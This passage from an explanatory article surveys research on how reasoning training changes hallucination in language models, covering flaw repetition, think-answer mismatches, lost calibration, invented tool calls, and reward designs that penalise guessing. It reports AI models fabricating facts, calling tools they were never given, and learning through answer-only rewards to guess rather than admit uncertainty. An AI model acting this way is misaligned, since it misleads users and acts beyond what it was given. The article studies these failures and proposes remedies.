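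Yao and colleagues also used different kinds of baselines for different models. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four models that improved, they compared the same model with reasoning on and off, which doesn't measure the effect of training. They compared most of the models trained in one stage with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat training.

Imitation can look harmful or helpful depending on the model used for comparison. In one study, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 7.4% on SimpleQA, below the 9.7% of its base model. Zeng and colleagues measured almost the same score for it but compared it with the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored only 5.3%. The chat model declined many questions, which may be why it scored lower than the base model.

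R1-Zero is another exception, because it had only reinforcement learning yet matched the finished R1 on SimpleQA. It is about 20 times as large as the largest of the three models Yao and colleagues tested in that group, so reinforcement learning alone may do less damage in a bigger model.

### Loops, mismatches and lost calibration

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to search the models' wrong answers for two behaviours. One was flaw repetition, in which the reasoning trace keeps returning to the same faulty idea in slightly different words. For example, DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning, was asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It made up a line beginning "Life is a game of fear" and repeated variations on it until it reached its length limit.

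In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered Fred Hager. (The band was Jelly Roll Morton's, although the paper lists Keppard as correct.)

Flaw repetition appeared in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, and mismatches appeared in 4% to 5%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training, the figures were about 6% and 1%. Even in DeepMath-Zero, more than three-quarters of the errors showed neither behaviour. DeepMath-Zero is also much smaller, with 7 billion parameters to GLM's 32 billion, which may account for some of the difference.

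Yao and colleagues then measured agreement among ten sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose for the three models with one stage of training, from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Yao and colleagues also trained probes to test whether the models still represented their uncertainty internally, but nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. The table probably contains an error, so it can't support the conclusion that training erased this information.

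DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA after training. It may have kept most of its knowledge and become worse at retrieving it, or at stopping once it has found an answer. It seems less likely that the losses came from training overwriting stored facts, because training changed GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters nearly 300 times as much, on average, as DeepMath-Zero's, and GLM improved.

### The case against reinforcement learning

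*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models and found more hallucination in every reasoning model, including R1, which had both stages of training. A survey by Hu and colleagues treats the disagreement between this result and that of Yao and colleagues as unresolved.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because four of the six reasoning models had only imitated R1's traces. Both studies agree that such models do worse. The disagreement is mainly over R1, and here the studies measured different things. Yao and colleagues counted right answers. On two of their three tests, TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, Li and Ng counted untruthful ones. R1 could have more of both if it abstains less, as o3 does. Higher scores are better in this selection of their results:

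| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |

The results for o1 don't fit the general claim. It beat GPT-4o, a chat model from the same company, on all three tests.

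Some of the low scores also seem too low to be explained by hallucination. In HaluEval, a model chooses which of two answers is correct, so guessing would score about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. A model that lacks knowledge shouldn't do that much worse than chance, so many of its responses may have been unfinished or unreadable. DeepSeek also built this model from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, and some of its weakness may come from that earlier training.

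Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer.

Their first point is that learning becomes erratic when right answers are rare. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* and only right answers produce an update, the variance of the updates relative to the square of their average is

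(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

A model that is right half the time gives one wrong answer for each right one, while a model that is right once in a hundred attempts gives 99. In the second case, the model learns nothing from most attempts, and an occasional success changes it a lot. Li and Ng also argue that the model has to keep its output varied to find right answers, and that this variety leads it to make things up. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change.

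These arguments explain why rewarding only the answer can fail to remove an error, but not why it would add new ones. The argument about variety also conflicts with several studies, described in the survey by Hu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made models' output less varied.

### Rewarding supported steps

Li and Ng's remedy is to grade the steps too. They trained models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. For the factual questions, a separate model compared each sentence of the trace with the passages and scored it 1 if they supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise:

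reward = 1 if the answer is right + average score of the sentences

If a trace reaches the right answer and six of its ten sentences are supported, three neutral and one contradicted, it earns 1 + (6 − 1) ÷ 10 = 1.5. The method also reverses the advantage for individual sentences, so training makes a contradicted sentence less likely even if the trace reached the right answer, and a supported one more likely even if the answer was wrong.

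This training raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Scores on HaluEval and MATH-500 were lower with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, and with a version that used the new reward but did not reverse the advantage for individual sentences. The traces from this training were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO but contained more supported statements.

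This agrees with the chemistry experiment, in which rewarding verified claims reduced fabrication without shortening the traces. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies the same idea to small reasoning models and argues that most earlier methods check only whether the answer is correct. All such rewards need a reference to check the steps against. Gai and colleagues' reward for gradual confidence needs no such reference, but it doesn't check whether individual steps are true.

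### Invented tool calls

Reasoning training can also make a model more likely to invent actions. Many AI systems can call tools, which are programs that do things like look up the weather, search files or make payments. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when the tool they need is missing, using two requests for each of 296 tools. The first request names the tool, for example by telling the model to use "get_restaurant_address", but the model has no tools. The second describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the model should say it can't help. Another language model judged whether it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

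The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about tool use and tested it every 100 steps. The model hallucinated more as it improved at the training task. It also hallucinated more when they trained it only on school mathematics, so practice in calling tools can't be the whole cause.

They then repeated the tool training without the reasoning step, and afterwards tried two remedies on the model that reasoned:

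| | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| … plus an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| … plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The two training runs used the same data, reward and settings, so the gap between them is the best evidence that reasoning matters. But the model trained without reasoning also learned much less. If its hallucination rates had kept rising in proportion to its score, they would have reached about 60% in the first test and 89% in the second at a score of 0.45. That would explain nearly half of the increase in the first test and about three-quarters in the second. Comparing versions of the two models with equal scores would separate the effect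 of reasoning from the effect of learning the task.

The prompt may also have contributed. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt included an instruction for reasoning models to think and then call functions, which encourages a call even when none is appropriate.

A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the change. The trained model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of ordinary tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

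Turning on reasoning in an already trained model had a smaller and less consistent effect. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Qwen3-32B's rate rose by about four percentage points in both tests. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) call the relationship causal in the abstract of the conference version but describe these findings as an association in the full paper. The training experiments are clearer evidence that the whole training process has a causal effect than that reasoning alone does.

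Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal representations before and after the mathematics training. Those of mathematics questions barely changed, while those of tool requests shifted considerably, which could help explain why mathematics training affects tool use. But they didn't include ordinary text on other subjects, so the shift may affect everything except mathematics.

Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, reduced hallucination substantially. In half of the examples, the better response admitted that a tool was missing. In the rest, the tool was available and the better response used it, to stop the model from refusing everything. But the model lost almost half of what it had gained on the training task and still hallucinated more than before the reasoning training.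 Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two remedies. They didn't try a reward that penalizes invented calls during the original training.

### Why guessing pays

Some false answers originate before either stage of reasoning training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a proof about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but the paper argues that the usual grading discourages abstaining.

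Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the paper examined grade this way. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when a search finds nothing.

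The proposed solution is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. For an answer with probability *p* of being right,

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

An answer's expected score is positive only when its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should give it. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

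The argument concerns benchmarks, but it applies directly to reinforcement learning, where the reward often has the same form. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a factual question, with one right guess, five wrong guesses and ten replies of "I don't know". GRPO would give these advantages:

| | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
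| Penalty of 3 points | +1.29 | −1.46 | +0.60 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong guess, and strongly reinforces a guess that happens to be right. Penalizing wrong answers makes training reinforce "I don't know" instead. Right guesses are still reinforced the most, but wrong guesses are five times as common.

It is less clear how far this incentive explains the behaviour of real reasoning models. Developers mostly use answer-only rewards for mathematics and code, where the question contains what the model needs, so the habit of always answering would have to carry over to questions of fact. Yin and colleagues' mathematics experiment makes that plausible, since it raised the rate of invented tool calls without any training on tools.

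### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

Several groups have changed the reward to encourage models to abstain or to state their confidence honestly. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this for questions with missing information, and Anthropic's fellows did it for forecasts. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* also describes LoVeC, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence.

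A reward can combine correctness with calibration by subtracting the Brier score:

reward = 1 if the answer is right − (stated confidence − 1 if the answer is right)²

A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability *p* of being right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² is never negative, a model that earns nothing for abstaining still does better by guessing and reporting low confidence. A developer who wants the model to abstain needs to reward abstaining separately or penalize errors more heavily.

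Larger reasoning budgets could undermine any of these rewards if the extra reasoning makes the model more confident in wrong answers, as it did by seven points for o3-mini in Mei and colleagues' tests. With a confidence threshold of 75%, a model that would have withheld a wrong answer at 70% confidence would give it at 77%.

The training results above don't show whether the benefits last when a model reasons for longer. Li and Ng limited responses to 2,048 tokens during training, and the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues trained to abstain wrote shorter traces than before. Researchers could test this directly by raising the reasoning effort of a model trained this way on the same closed-book questions and checking whether it still abstains on the ones it declined at low effort.
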